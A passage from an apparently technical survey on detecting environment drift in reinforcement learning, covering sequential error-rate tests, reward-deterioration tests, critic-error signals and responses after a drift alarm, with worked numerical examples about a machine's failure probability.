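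If the average error rate never rises by more than the tolerance, the probability that the test ever raises an alarm is at most the chosen limit δ. This holds even if the data keep drifting, provided the observations are independent. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a drift in which the share of one class rose in steps from 25% to 85%, and the test consistently detected the harmful increase in errors. Of the several ways they distorted images of handwritten digits, only shifting the digits consistently raised the error rate enough to matter.

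The test needs the correct labels, although they may arrive late. It also averages over the whole deployment, so it is slow to detect a rise in errors that starts late. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and the error rate rises by 0.10 after the first 100,000 predictions. The average increase passes the tolerance only after another 100,000 predictions, even without any noise. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe how to avoid this by starting a separate test at every step, but the guarantee then covers only the average time to a false alarm.

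Other tests check whether the current decision is still good enough. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) describes a test that raises an alarm when the deployed decision has become worse than the best alternative by more than a set tolerance. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) uses past data to test whether the optimal policy has changed over time. When the machine's failure probability rises from 0.04 to 0.14, full speed is still the best policy, so a test of the decision should not raise an alarm, although a test of the budget could.

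These methods give many operators more useful information than a check of B would, but they do not show whether the drift has stayed within B. Performance can still be good when a guarantee that depends on the budget no longer holds.

### Reward, state sequences and critic errors

Rewards are usually the easiest signal to collect. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) presents a test for agents whose policy no longer changes. Rewards within an episode are correlated and some steps are noisier than others, so the test weights each step using covariances estimated from earlier reference episodes. If rewards are normally distributed and fall by the same amount at every step, no test with the same false alarm rate detects the fall more often. In simulated control tasks, the test detected deterioration faster and more often than three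 alternatives, in some cases by orders of magnitude. The experiments used up to 10,000 reference episodes, though 300 gave reasonable results on the HalfCheetah robot.

A fall in reward can also prove that some of the budget has been used. If the reward function is fixed and a fixed policy's long-run average reward falls by x, some row of the kernel must have moved by an L1 distance of at least 2x/h, where h is the policy's bias span before the change. At full speed, a rise in the failure probability from 0.10 to 0.20 lowers the average reward from 0.833 to 0.714. With h = 1.67, this fall implies a variation of at least 0.14, and the true variation is 0.2.

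The kernel can drift while the average reward stays constant. If the failure probability doubles from 0.10 to 0.20 and the repair probability doubles from 0.5 to 1, the average reward at full speed stays at 0.833, although the repair row has moved by an L1 distance of 1. An unused action can also improve without changing the observed reward.

The sequence of visited states would reveal the first of these changes, since breakdowns would become more frequent but shorter. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) compares such sequences directly instead of estimating every transition probability. The comparison requires the policy to stay the same, because a new policy also changes the sequences. This method, too, misses changes in the effects of actions the agent never takes.

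Many learning agents also have a critic, the component that predicts future reward. Its predictions become less accurate when the dynamics change. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, use this error to make an agent act more randomly after a change and less randomly in stable periods. Across 12 tasks and four patterns of drift, their method reduced the performance lost to drift and sped up recovery from abrupt changes.

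Their guarantee assumes that the signal derived from the critic's error is never smaller than the true drift, which they define as movement of the optimal policy. They calibrate the signal on tasks where they inject drift of known size. If the assumption held in deployment, the signal could support a claim that drift has stayed below some level. It could not prove that drift had exceeded the budget, because that requires a signal that is never larger than the true drift. The critic's error can also rise because training is going badly, and it reflects only data the agent has collected.

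### After an alarm

If the one-sided test raises an alarm, guarantees based on B no longer apply to the run as a whole, except with probability α. The test gives only a lower bound on the variation, so the alarm does not supply a new budget.

A planner can double the assumed budget at each alarm. With probability at least 1 − α, the assumed budget then never exceeds twice the true variation, unless it started above that level. It may still be too low, because the test undercounts variation. A robust planner can also centre its uncertainty set on recent estimates if it enlarges the set to cover their sampling error and any future drift.

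Restarting a learner removes outdated data but does not restore the budget. The regret bound for the whole run still includes all the variation so far, and the period after the restart needs its own budget.

A fixed safe policy helps only if its safety does not depend on the same assumption. Gentle running protects the operator against a higher failure probability at full speed, but not against slower repairs, which affect both policies. Greenberg and Mannor list manual control, retraining, diagnosis and a complete stop as possible responses, and note that a car cannot be retrained with a passenger inside. Handing control to a person avoids relying on B only if that person does not use the outdated model.

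Monitoring can also shorten the period over which an operator must assume a limit on drift. If every important change triggers an alarm within 400,000 steps, and the response is safe, the limit only has to hold over those steps instead of the whole run. Keeping the L1 drift below 0.1 during that time still requires an average rate below 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per step, which the data collected so far cannot guarantee either.
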